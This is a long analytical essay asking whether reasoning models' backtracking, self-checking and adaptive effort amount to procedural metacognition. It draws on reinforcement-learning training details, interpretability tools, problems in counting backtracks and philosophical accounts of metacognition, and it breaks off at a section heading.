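# Backtracking, self-verification and adaptive effort in reasoning models: are they a form of procedural metacognition?

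## What reasoning models do when they stop and reconsider

Reasoning models are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The models often interrupt a solution with "wait" or "hmm", recheck an earlier step, and sometimes fix a mistake there. They also tend to write more on hard problems than on easy ones.

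Psychologists and philosophers call something similar in people and animals procedural metacognition, which means regulating one's own thinking using signals such as uncertainty, without thinking about one's thoughts. There is disagreement about whether the models' behaviour meets that description or is only a pattern of text that training rewarded. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the models work and what researchers measure when they report that a model "backtracks".

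A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model generates text in the same way, first writing a reasoning trace between a pair of markers and then a final answer. "Wait" is one of tens of thousands of tokens, and it has some probability of coming next at every point in the trace.

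### A worked trace

A shop sells 17 boxes of 24 pencils, and customers return 15 pencils. How many pencils has the shop sold, net of returns? The right answer is 393. Here is an invented trace, much shorter than real ones.

| Line | Text | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I need 17 × 24, and from that I subtract 15. | Plan |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 398. | Error (17 × 4 is 68) |
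| 3 | 398 − 15 = 383, so the answer is 383. | First answer proposal, wrong |
| 4 | Wait, 17 × 4 is 68. So 17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 15 = 393. The answer is 393. | Interruption and correction; second proposal |
| 5 | Let me check with a different split: 10 × 24 = 240 and 7 × 24 = 168, which makes 408. Minus 15, the answer is 393. | Needless re-check; third proposal |
| 6 | Wait, did customers return 15 pencils or 15 boxes? Pencils. So the answer is 393. | Needless re-check; fourth proposal |
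| 7 | 393 | Final answer, after the trace |

An answer proposal is a sentence that states a candidate answer the model could stop at. The term comes from *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), which excludes mere guesses such as "maybe the answer is 393".

Backtracking means abandoning or revising a line of reasoning, or an answer, already in the trace. Self-verification means checking a step or answer already written, whether or not anything changes as a result. Lines 4, 5 and 6 are all self-verification, but only line 4 is also backtracking. The word "wait" isn't a reliable sign of backtracking, because it opens both line 4, which corrects the sum, and line 6, which corrects nothing.

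A model can also backtrack without writing "wait". Suppose line 2 had stopped after 17 × 20 = 340 and the trace had continued with "17 × 25 = 425, minus 17 is 408." The model would have dropped one method for another, but a search for words like "wait" would miss it.

Checks that change nothing also appear in real traces, including traces used as training material. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek's report on its influential reasoning model, includes one. The problem is to find a whole number n for which a certain minimum is also a whole number. The trace reaches a compact formula for the minimum, then continues "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It restates the steps of the derivation, confirms them and goes on to the correct answer, n = 12.

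In adaptive effort, the third behaviour, the amount of reasoning varies with the problem or the state of the solution. No single trace can show this. One has to compare the pencil trace with the trace for 2 + 3, or compare what the model writes after a shaky step with what it writes after a solid one. DeepSeek reports that its model's effort varies with the problem. The model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though it still reasons to excess on some simple questions. Researchers call that excess overthinking. Lines 5 and 6 are a small example of it, whereas stopping at line 3 would have been underthinking.

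### How training rewards such text

The central step in training is trial and error with an automatic marker. In *DeepSeek-R1* the procedure runs like this for a mathematics problem. The model writes 16 separate solutions to the same question. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (a further reward covers the format of the output). Each solution then receives a score relative to its group, which the paper calls the advantage:

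$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes solutions with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. To keep the change small, the training method caps how much any one update can gain from shifting a solution's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

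Each solution gets a single score, so if the pencil trace is one of the 4 right ones, training makes the correction in line 4 more likely, along with the pointless re-checks in lines 5 and 6. The reward doesn't depend on length, so the re-checks don't lower it as long as the trace stays under the maximum (32,768 tokens for most of the run). Over many problems, though, a "wait" that occurs more often in right solutions than in wrong ones will become more likely overall. This kind of training could therefore teach a model to interrupt itself where an error is likely, or it could teach a habit of interrupting that does little harm, and the procedure alone isn't enough to tell which.

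*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one variant of the recipe that drops the division by the standard deviation and another that discards questions on which no sampled solution succeeds. The model can't learn from such questions, because when all 16 scores are zero, every score equals the mean. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) sampled only 4 solutions per question and added rewards for covering the evidence and for reasoning from evidence towards an explanation. The trained model backtracked more, although neither added reward was explicitly for backtracking.

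DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning alone to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose use of "wait" rose abruptly during training. For the released DeepSeek-R1, the company added a stage of imitation before the main reinforcement learning. It took correct traces from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational, first-person style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same style. It preferred traces that included reflection and verification. DeepSeek acknowledges in its paper that the "vivid reasoning patterns" users see mostly reflect the company's own engineering. Phrases like "wait, let me check" in such a model are therefore partly a style it was taught before the main reinforcement learning began. Combining imitation with reinforcement learning has since become the dominant approach, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of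 Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

Distillation passes this style on to smaller models. A large model writes many traces, a filter keeps those with correct answers, and a smaller model learns to reproduce them by ordinary next-word prediction. DeepSeek's supervised collection held about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that small models did better after distillation than after the same reinforcement learning applied to them directly. Many experiments on backtracking use distilled models. During distillation, these models learn where to write "wait" from another model's text, without being rewarded for a "wait" of their own.

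### Tools for looking inside

To find out what happens inside a model when it writes "wait", researchers study its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. At each token, the model holds a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Entropy needs only the output probabilities. It measures how widely they are spread:

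$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Suppose that after line 3 only two continuations have any probability, "Wait" and the marker that ends the trace.

- With probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit.
- With probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, H = 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, compute this at every token and average it over the trace. The average needs careful reading. A model can split its probability evenly between "so" and "therefore" while everything it might write next leads to 393. Entropy over words and entropy over answers are different quantities.

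A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on multiple-choice questions to predict the model's final choice from the first part of its reasoning trace. Probes that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, but probes that weighted and pooled the activations of all tokens so far succeeded. This shows that the activations contain information about the final choice, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

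Forced early answering gets at the same thing without a classifier. Boppana and colleagues cut the trace at some point, add a demand for the answer, and read the model's probabilities for the four options. Cut the pencil trace after line 2 and the model will probably give 383; cut it after line 4 and it should give 393. If it does so with near certainty, lines 5 and 6 weren't needed to find the answer. (The demand is foreign text that the model wouldn't have written at that point, so the result may differ a little from what it was about to do.)

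Steering changes the activations instead of only reading them. To build a confidence direction, Cheng and colleagues take points where the model proposes an answer, append the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and read the expected digit. They sort the proposals into high and low confidence, average the activations of 100 from each group, and subtract the low average from the high one. They then add a multiple of this difference to the residual stream while the model runs, and check whether "wait" becomes more or less probable. A change shows that the direction can influence the behaviour, but as they point out, it doesn't guarantee that the unsteered model relies on the direction to the same extent.

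### What counts as one backtrack

All of these tools require a behaviour to explain, but the literature has an easily missed problem with measuring that behaviour. We can't say how often reasoning models backtrack until we choose what unit to count. In the pencil trace, the count ranges from zero to four depending on the unit.

| Unit | Count in the pencil trace |
| --- | --- |
| Interrupting words, short list ("wait", "hmm", "but") | 2 |
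| Interrupting words, longer list that includes "check" | 3 |
| Revisions of a step or an answer | 1 |
| Changes of strategy | 0 |
| Chunks of reasoning, each with its own answer | 4 |
| Answer proposals | 4, with 2 distinct answers |
| Proposals before the last that an interrupting word follows | 2 of 3 |

The easiest way to measure reconsideration is to count words that may signal it. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses ten expressions, including "but", "wait" and "not sure". In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) took the most frequent words from 32 runs of one model on competition problems. Their list includes "now", "any" and "other", but many sentences use "now" without signaling reconsideration. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility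 of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a list that includes "actually" and "rather than". It describes its count as a surface measure that hasn't yet been checked against hand labels and is fit for comparing conditions but not for counting real revisions.

Other researchers have a second language model judge the trace, and the result then depends on the instructions it is given. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the judge looks for places where the model finds that a path won't work and explicitly goes back to try a different approach. Line 4 would not count, because it keeps the approach and fixes a product. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) would count line 4, because its definition includes any local reconsideration, such as redoing a derivation.

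Those two definitions produce very different counts. *ReasonOps* (2026) used a judge model to sort 1,294 backtracking events from graduate-level science questions by scope. The judge classified 85.4% as re-checking a single calculation or claim, 12.8% as reopening a sub-problem, and 1.6% as abandoning the strategy. Counting only changes of strategy therefore excludes about 98% of the events that the broader definition includes.

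A third approach divides the trace into pieces. Wang and colleagues use "thinking chunks" that each end in an intermediate answer. Boppana and colleagues split the trace at every blank line and have a judge mark the paragraphs that contain a turn in the reasoning. Cheng and colleagues count answer proposals. In three 32-billion-parameter models, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer 5.7 to 10.2 times per trace on average. An interrupting word directly followed 52% to 62% of the earlier proposals but fewer than 2% of the final ones.

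Models can backtrack without putting their reasoning into words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason entirely in internal steps. It defines a backtrack as a case where one option leads for at least three steps, then a different option later leads for at least three steps and is the final answer. By this definition, the basic version of the model backtracked in 32% of instances.

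Two of these results are not directly comparable. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found a shift of reasoning in only about 6.31% of more than a million traces, even though their prompts invited reconsideration. Cheng and colleagues found an interrupting word after more than half of all proposals before the last. The first figure is a share of traces and the second a share of proposals. The first count also required both a verbal cue and a judge's verdict that the reasoning had shifted, while a bare "but" was enough for the second. The tasks and models differ too, with the first study mostly using a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The counting methods alone can produce a large gap, since a thousand copies of the pencil trace would yield 0% on a strict count of strategy changes and 67% on the count of words after proposals.

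Even when the unit of measurement stays the same, results vary by task. In Cheng and colleagues' data, about 40% of proposals were interrupted on grade-school arithmetic, compared with 67% to 78% on competition mathematics. Their automatic labelling also missed about a fifth of the proposals that the researchers had marked by hand in mathematical traces. And a developer who rewrites training traces in a chattier style can raise every word-based count without adding any corrections. Evidence that backtracking helps, or that it follows a model's uncertainty, therefore applies to the unit in which it was measured and may not apply to others.

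In the pencil trace, "wait" appears once after a wrong answer and once after a right one, and line 5 begins without it. What makes a model write "wait" at one point and not another?

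## Procedural metacognition: regulating thought without thinking about thought

A person who stops halfway through a sum and goes back usually does so because something seemed wrong. Psychologists call this metacognition, and Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describes it as an everyday process in which we observe ourselves and adjust as we learn, remember and decide. Researchers agree that people do this, but disagree about how much of it requires thinking about one's own mind.

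### Monitoring and control

Most researchers use vocabulary from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides cognition into an object level and a meta-level. The object level does the work, such as memorizing a list, searching memory or adding numbers, and the meta-level supervises it. Monitoring informs the meta-level about how the work is going, and control lets it start, continue or end an activity. A system that regulates itself needs monitoring as well as control, because control alone provides no information about the object level.

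The relation is one-way because the meta-level contains a model of the object level, but not the reverse. This rules out a mechanism that acts without feedback, and also one that gathers information but can't intervene. The second kind could easily occur in a language model, if its activations encoded the chance of error but nothing in the model used that information.

The main human examples come from the case of a student preparing for an exam.

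- For a word she can recall now, she makes a judgment of learning, which is a prediction about whether she will still recall it in the exam.
- For a word she can't recall now, she may have a feeling of knowing, a sense that she knows it anyway and would get it later.
- Once she has produced an answer, she has more or less confidence in it. At the low end is the sense of error, as when the total of a bill looks wrong before one has found the mistake.

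Each of these can guide what she does next. In Nelson and Narens's model, she stops studying a word when her judgment of learning reaches the level of mastery she set beforehand. A very quick feeling of knowing seems to determine whether she searches her memory at all. People can judge fairly accurately whether they know an answer faster than they can produce it, which is how a quiz contestant can buzz first and recall afterwards. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of recall in which the feeling also ends searches that are unlikely to succeed and keeps promising ones going.

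These signals can guide behaviour even when they are badly calibrated. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students studied each item until they were sure they would get it right, and then recalled only 49% of the items. The different judgments don't correlate strongly with one another, so they probably track different aspects of memory. Anyone looking for similar signals in a language model shouldn't expect to find a single accurate one.

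Nelson and Narens also study introspective reports without assuming that they are accurate. They compare this to the way a student of optics examines a telescope, including its distortions, whereas an early astronomer trusted it to show the sky as it is. "I'm not sure about this step" in a reasoning trace should be treated the same way, as behaviour that needs explaining and that may or may not describe anything inside the model.

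### Proust's case

The usual description of metacognition, "thinking about thinking", suggests that the student with a feeling of knowing has to think "I know this". That thought would be a metarepresentation, a representation of a representation as such, and to form it she would need concepts like *know* and *believe*.

The philosopher Joëlle Proust has long argued that metacognition doesn't require thinking about one's own thoughts. In her short commentary *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?* (2003), she holds that it needs only "process-reflexivity", in which a system with a particular task monitors its own internal feedback using quantitative cues. People, who have a theory of mind, can redescribe such an episode as "I realized I didn't know", but the regulation doesn't depend on the redescription.

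Proust (2007), in *Metacognition and metarepresentation*, distinguishes metacognition from metarepresentation by their properties. One property she assigns only to metacognition is causal contiguity, meaning that the evaluation is part of the same causal loop as the activity it evaluates. My feeling of knowing a name is in such a loop with my search for it, but I can think about what Napoleon believed without being in any such loop with him. Metarepresentation is recursive without limit (she thinks that I think that she thinks...) and inferentially promiscuous, meaning that such a thought can serve as a premise alongside any other thought. A tip-of-the-tongue feeling has neither property; it varies in strength and prompts more or less searching.

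In *The Philosophy of Metacognition* (2013), Proust proposes that thought is regulated by signals she calls noetic feelings, which she takes to be nonconceptual. She calls this regulation procedural metacognition and reserves "analytic metacognition" for thoughts that use concepts of mental states. Langland-Hassan sets out and criticizes her account in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*.

The mechanism has two parts, which she calls accumulators. When someone must say whether a patch of dots is dense or sparse, the first accumulator gathers evidence from the dots for each answer, and the person answers when one side leads by a certain margin, say 3 units. The second adjusts that margin based on earlier successes and failures. If answers at a margin of 3 have often been wrong, it might raise the margin to 5, and the person looks longer next time. The second accumulator thus tracks how reliable the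 first has been, without any concept of belief or error.

Proust thinks noetic feelings express properties of a cognitive process, such as how it is unfolding or how easily an answer comes (fluency), rather than mental states or the content the process is about. She locates these properties in the neural vehicle. Langland-Hassan thinks that is a mistake, because the two accumulators are a computational model that other hardware could run. If he is right, the mechanism itself doesn't require a brain.

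### The objection that this is only decision under uncertainty

The philosopher Peter Carruthers says in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that the word "metacognition" covers two kinds of process. Executive processes monitor and control other processes, while metarepresentational processes represent them. *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019) points out that attention controls perception, but that nobody thinks attention is a form of metacognition. It argues that psychologists who study humans have always meant the metarepresentational kind, and cites Nelson and Narens among others.

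They apply this to tasks in which an animal or a person can decline a hard question and move on. When a patch of dots could be either dense or sparse, the participant imagines pressing "dense", anticipates a likely penalty and finds that prospect unattractive, so declining looks better. Every step is first-order, meaning it concerns the world (the dots, the button, the penalty) and not the participant's own mind. Uncertainty guides the choice, but the participant need not be aware of it. A human participant may say afterwards that she felt unsure, but this may be an interpretation she made only after choosing.

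The psychologist Josef Perner has a simpler version, which Langland-Hassan calls Perner's Challenge: the participant may be judging only that the question is difficult. That judgment depends on the participant's abilities, but it is still about the question, just as "this room is hot" is about the room even though it depends on the state of the speaker.

Some data support Carruthers and Williams. With Nicholson and others, they gave autistic and non-autistic adults two tasks, one in which they could decline hard questions and another in which they stated their confidence. If both tasks drew on the same monitoring, performance on one should have correlated with performance on the other, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic participants did as well as the others on the declining task but worse on the stated-confidence task. Skill at inferring other people's mental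 states correlated with performance only on the stated-confidence task.

Carruthers and Williams conclude that declining isn't metacognitive. But Proust expects much the same result, since she holds that procedural and analytic metacognition are distinct capacities. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that two separate capacities would fit the data, but they see little reason to believe in them. The result is a bigger problem for Langland-Hassan, who proposes to save procedural metacognition by making it a component of analytic metacognition.

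Proust has two replies to the objection. The first is that choosing between dense and sparse requires different information from assessing one's uncertainty about the choice, which is why her mechanism has two accumulators. Langland-Hassan is not satisfied, because the second accumulator can be described as learning how difficult a question can be and still be worth answering, in which case it too concerns the task. Proust's second reply is methodological. Proust (2019) argues that defining metacognition as second-order makes theory a matter of definition and harms research.

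The second reply seems fair to me as far as the word goes, though it doesn't show what the signal is about.

 

Langland-Hassan's own proposal draws a more useful distinction, between difficulty judged by one's own attempt and difficulty judged by an objective standard. He suggests that a creature could learn to move from "this question is very hard" to "I don't know the answer", provided it judges difficulty by its own attempt. If two solvers of unequal skill face the same question, a difficulty cue that predicts error for any solver is the same for both, but a signal from each solver's own attempt can differ. Researchers can test for that difference without settling what the signal is about.

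### Four conditions

Leave out feelings, which nobody knows how to look for in a language model, and Proust's account suggests four conditions. A system regulates its thinking by procedural metacognition when:

1. a signal arises from the system's own processing of the task;
2. the signal predicts whether that processing will succeed;
3. the signal changes the processing;
4. the signal has this effect because it predicts success.

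Suppose some internal quantity is low just after the model writes "the answer is 383" in the pencil trace. If it tends to be low when the model's answers are wrong, and the low value makes "wait" more likely, this would satisfy the first three conditions. The quantity only has to predict wrong answers better than chance, like the confidence of the students, who recalled half of what they were sure of.

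The "because" in the last condition refers to the model's training history. If writing "wait" often rescues a solution when the quantity is low but rarely when it is high, training that rewards right answers can strengthen the link between low values and "wait". If the quantity were unrelated to errors, the reward would not systematically strengthen that link. But the link could also come from imitation. People write hesitantly when they are unsure, and a model that learned to imitate them might hesitate in similar places even if hesitating had never improved its answers.

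### The argument for reasoning models

With these conditions, the case for procedural metacognition in reasoning models has four premises:

1. Meeting the four conditions is enough for procedural metacognition.
2. Reasoning models carry a signal that arises from their own processing and predicts whether their current answer or line of reasoning is right.
3. That signal brings about backtracking, checking or stopping.
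4. It came to do so because it predicts success.

If all four are true, the behaviour the signal causes is procedural metacognition. This may be true of only some of a model's behaviours. For example, a model could stop reasoning because of a confidence signal but still re-check its work out of habit.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The conditions suffice | Hard cases, and arguments about what the concept is for |
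| 2. The models carry the signal | Whether probes or output probabilities predict correctness better than difficulty cues do |
| 3. The signal brings about the behaviour | Whether backtracking, checking or stopping changes when researchers raise, lower or remove the signal |
| 4. It does so because it predicts success | How the link develops in training, and whether it still develops when reward doesn't depend on being right |

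Each premise needs its own evidence. The probes of Boppana and colleagues predicted which option a model would finally choose. That isn't yet evidence for premise 2, because a model can settle firmly on a wrong answer. A probe that predicted correctness would support premise 2 but leave premise 3 open, since the model might not use the information, as with the spy.

Oh and Gobet turn Nelson and Narens's framework into an algorithm for language models, but present no experiments. They argue that current designs generate and verify but lack a monitoring stage before generation. Their argument concerns the stages that engineers build around a model, and a trained network could have learned to do some monitoring internally without anyone designing a stage for it.

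Premise 4 is the hardest to test, especially in distilled models. If the student model's uncertainty happens to be high where its teacher wrote "wait", training may link uncertainty to writing "wait" because it predicts the teacher's text, whether or not it also predicts the student's success. The premise could then be true of the teacher but false of the student, even if their traces look alike.

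### Hard cases

The conditions exclude a thermostat, which fails the first of them because it isn't working anything out that could go well or badly. It registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, so what it monitors and changes is the room.

A spelling checker flags mistakes in someone else's text, and those flags don't indicate whether the checker itself is doing well. A checker could also propose corrections and run a slower analysis of the whole sentence whenever its two best candidates score almost equally. This second checker would meet all four conditions, because the near-tie arises from its own processing and predicts a wrong correction, and its designer made it trigger the slower analysis for that reason.

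A search program that backtracks at dead ends is closer to what reasoning models do. When a sudoku solver finds a cell with no legal digit left, for example, it returns to its last guess. But the dead end is a fact about the grid, and any solver with the same digits in the same cells would face it. The signal isn't specific to this solver's processing, so the solver doesn't meet the first condition. A program that tracks how many dead ends its own guessing rule has produced, and changes the rule when there are too many, does meet the conditions.

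It's more reasonable to accept that simple programs like the improved checker and the improved solver have a little procedural metacognition than to require that a system learn the link between signal and response for itself. That requirement would exclude both programs, but it would also exclude any animal born with such a link, which seems a serious drawback.

A person who goes back to check that he locked a door meets the conditions if he does so when his memory of turning the key is faint and faint memories do make an unlocked door more likely. Someone who checks every night at eleven doesn't meet them, because he is following a routine rather than responding to a signal. A third person checks because he feels strong doubt, but the doubt comes just as often when the door is locked as when it isn't. He fails the second condition, even though he has every concept of mental states that Carruthers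 could require and can sincerely say that he isn't sure. Checking after feeling doubt or writing "I'm not sure" is therefore not enough to meet the conditions.

### Is the definition too cheap?

Langland-Hassan worries that a weak enough notion of metacognition would apply everywhere. When we move an arm, the brain predicts the result, compares it with what happens and corrects the movement. If metacognition occurs wherever one process monitors or calibrates another, he writes, then swatting a fly and jumping rope are metacognitive events.

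The four conditions exclude much of this, since correcting an arm's position isn't the same as regulating an attempt to work something out, but they don't exclude the spelling checker. Whether that is a fault depends on what the concept is for. The conditions are too weak for Langland-Hassan's purpose, which is to understand an organism's awareness of its own mind. They are better suited to asking why a model writes "wait" where it does, because they rule out some explanations. A model that interrupted itself after every third answer proposal would fail them, and so would one that responded only to how hard a problem looks.

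*Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026), a dissertation in cognitive science, sets a stricter standard. It accepts a fast, implicit form of metacognition that works through signals such as confidence, without explicit representations of one's mental states. But it distinguishes cognitive control, which regulates thinking to serve an outside goal, from metacognitive control, which serves an explicit goal about one's own mind, such as steadying one's attention. By this standard, a model that re-checks 17 × 24 to get the pencil count right would at most have cognitive control. So would a student who re-checks a sum only to get it right, though many psychologists would call her behaviour metacognitive. The standard suits skills like mindfulness, one of the dissertation's subjects, better than arithmetic.

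Meeting all four conditions wouldn't be enough for a model to introspect. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova criticizes a "lightweight" account on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. She points out that self-monitoring also occurs in sweating, in the immune system, and in a network of thermostats that adjusts the heating and reports to the owner's phone. She argues that introspection also requires a subject who persists over time and who can't mistake someone else's state for their own. Procedural metacognition as defined above requires neither, so her argument doesn't rule it out. It does rule out concluding that a model knows its own mind just because it regulates itself by a confidence signal.

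One of her examples also bears on the first condition. Comsa and Shanahan asked a language model to estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, from text it had just written, and it was often right. Zakharova objects that the model could have done the same with anyone else's text, because all the evidence was in the text. The same objection applies when a model reads "17 × 4 = 58" two lines up in its own trace and writes "wait". The error is real, but any competent reader of that line could have caught it.

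## Own uncertainty, cues in the text, or habit: three explanations of "wait"

When the model in the pencil trace writes "wait" right after a wrong answer, at least three things could have made that word likely.

One explanation is that the model writes "wait" because of its own uncertainty. Some internal quantity would track how well the current line of reasoning is going, and "wait" would become more likely when that quantity is low. If so, changing the quantity while leaving the text the same should change the probability of "wait".

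Another explanation is that the model writes "wait" in response to difficulty cues in the problem or the text. For example, the problem may involve two-digit multiplication, which most solvers find hard, or the text may contain "17 × 4 = 58", which is wrong regardless of who reads it. On this explanation, this particular model's chance of error has no additional effect on whether it writes "wait".

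The third explanation is habit. "Wait" often follows "so the answer is" in text the model learned to copy, or in solutions that earned reward, so the model writes it there. On this explanation, whether the model writes "wait" depends only on position and phrasing, not on how hard the problem is or how good the solution is.

The three explanations make different predictions. Suppose someone corrects the first three lines of the pencil trace, so that they give 68 and 393, and pastes them into two models whose training differs only in that one is much worse at multiplication. If the models' own uncertainty triggers "wait", the weaker multiplier should write it more often after line 3. If difficulty cues in the text trigger it, both models should write it equally often, because they have the same text, and both should write it less often if the shop sells 10 boxes instead of 17. If it is a habit,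 neither multiplication skill nor the number of boxes should matter, but rewording "so the answer is 393" as "that leaves 393 pencils" should change how often the models write "wait".

Real models may well combine all three. Here is an invented formula for the probability p that the next word is "wait":

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 2u + d + 1.5h$$

Let u be 1 when the model's confidence is low, d be 1 when the text contains a difficulty cue, and h be 1 right after an answer proposal, with each 0 otherwise. After line 3, d and h are both 1, so the formula gives an 82% chance that the model interrupts itself when its confidence is low and a 38% chance when it is high. A model like this responds to a confidence signal, but someone who looked only at the high-confidence cases would see only the effects of habit and cues.

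The causes can also form a chain. Seeing "17 × 24" might lower the model's confidence, which might then trigger "wait". That still fits the first explanation, as long as the internal quantity also responds to how the model's own attempt has gone.

### When the cue is the model's own hedge

The first two explanations are hard to distinguish when the model wrote the cue itself. If line 2 ended "so 17 × 24 = 398, I think", any reader could take the hedge as a reason to check, but the model may have written the hedge because it was uncertain.

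For comparison, a student might put a dot beside each exam answer she doubts and return to the dotted ones at the end. Anyone else could use the dots to check the same answers, but she is still regulating her own work because the dots came from her doubts. If she had dotted every fifth answer, or if a classmate had made the dots, following them wouldn't count as regulating her own work.

Likewise, when a model reads back a hedge in its reasoning trace, this counts as self-monitoring if a confidence signal caused the hedge and the hedge then causes the check. The text carries the signal to a later point in the trace. If the model wrote "I think" only because such sentences often end that way, the later check may be useful, but it isn't a response to the model's own uncertainty.

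A language model's activations depend only on the text so far and on its weights, the numbers set by training. If someone pastes a finished trace into the model, it computes the same activations, apart from rounding, as it would have computed while writing that trace, even if the trace came from elsewhere. The model therefore has no private record of its reasoning separate from the text.

The model does have its own weights, though, and they differ from those of other models. At "17 × 4 =" it may have given 58 a probability of 0.50 and 68 a probability of 0.45 before the program drew 58. A reader of the trace sees only the 58, but the activations behind the near-tie remain available when the model processes later tokens. A model better at multiplication would have had different activations at that point. A "wait" that depends on the near-tie is a response to the model's own processing, whereas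 one that depends on 58 being the wrong product is ordinary proofreading.

Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) makes a related distinction between "situational-reflection", on reasoning from another source, and "self-reflection", on the model's own output. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the OLMo-2 models, none of which had been through reinforcement learning. The situational tests mostly used correct solutions in which a stronger model had planted small errors, while the self-reflection tests used the checkpoints' own wrong solutions. In both, the researchers added "Wait," to the end of each solution and let the checkpoint continue.

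Of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset, 231 showed at least one case of situational-reflection and 154 showed at least one of self-reflection. These counts can't establish that models catch other people's mistakes more readily than their own. The situational datasets held between 605 and 9,070 questions and the self-reflection ones between 41 and 988, so there were far fewer chances to find a case of self-reflection. The researchers also kept only those self-reflection questions that every checkpoint of a given size had got wrong, which left the hardest ones. Because they wrote the "Wait," themselves, the experiment measures what a model can do after the word, not when a model would write it.

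### The "aha moment" and the models that came before it

The best-known story about where "wait" comes from is the "aha moment" in *DeepSeek-R1*. An intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, was looking for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$$

The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek leaves out some of the trace, but the lines printed before the interruption contain no algebraic error, and the first step afterwards is the same squaring as before. The printed lines therefore show the model starting over but don't show it correcting a mistake.

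DeepSeek also counted words across all 10,400 training steps. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. As a group, ten reflective words, including "mistake", "verify" and "but", became five to seven times as common. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that "alternatively" is another frequent sign of reconsideration in these models.

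DeepSeek takes the counts as evidence that the model learned new forms of reflection at particular stages. But the model's solutions were getting longer throughout, so any word could appear more often. At step 8,200 DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of a solution, and average length jumped. The spikes in "wait" came at about the same time, so some of the rise may be due more to length than to new forms of reflection.

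Nor did reinforcement learning have to invent the behaviour. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. Such a base model has learned only to predict text. It already wrote "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". In a question about Pascal's triangle it inserted the stage direction "awkward silence" and went on "Wait, I'm overthinking." People make that joke online, and it's hard to see where else the model could have got it. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that reflection didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. (If models reflect more on hard problems, that pattern could appear even where reflection helps.)

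Base models vary in this respect. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that one base model reflected unprompted in only about 0.6% of cases on a standard mathematics test, far less often than its counterpart distilled from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Even so, the base model's activations already differed between reflective passages and others. In Essential AI's experiments, accuracy after a misleading solution rose with the amount of pretraining, and the average correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of computation was 0.76. Training only to predict text therefore teaches a model to write "wait" and gives it some ability to correct an error afterwards.

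The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what a model can already do. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive behaviors that enable self-improving reasoners*, gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on a number puzzle called Countdown. Qwen improved far more. It already tended to verify, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target, and Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these behaviours before the reinforcement learning, it caught up, even if the examples reached wrong answers. A reward can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, and in this case the form of the behaviour mattered more at the start than whether it produced a correct answer.

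### How one reward can strengthen any of the three

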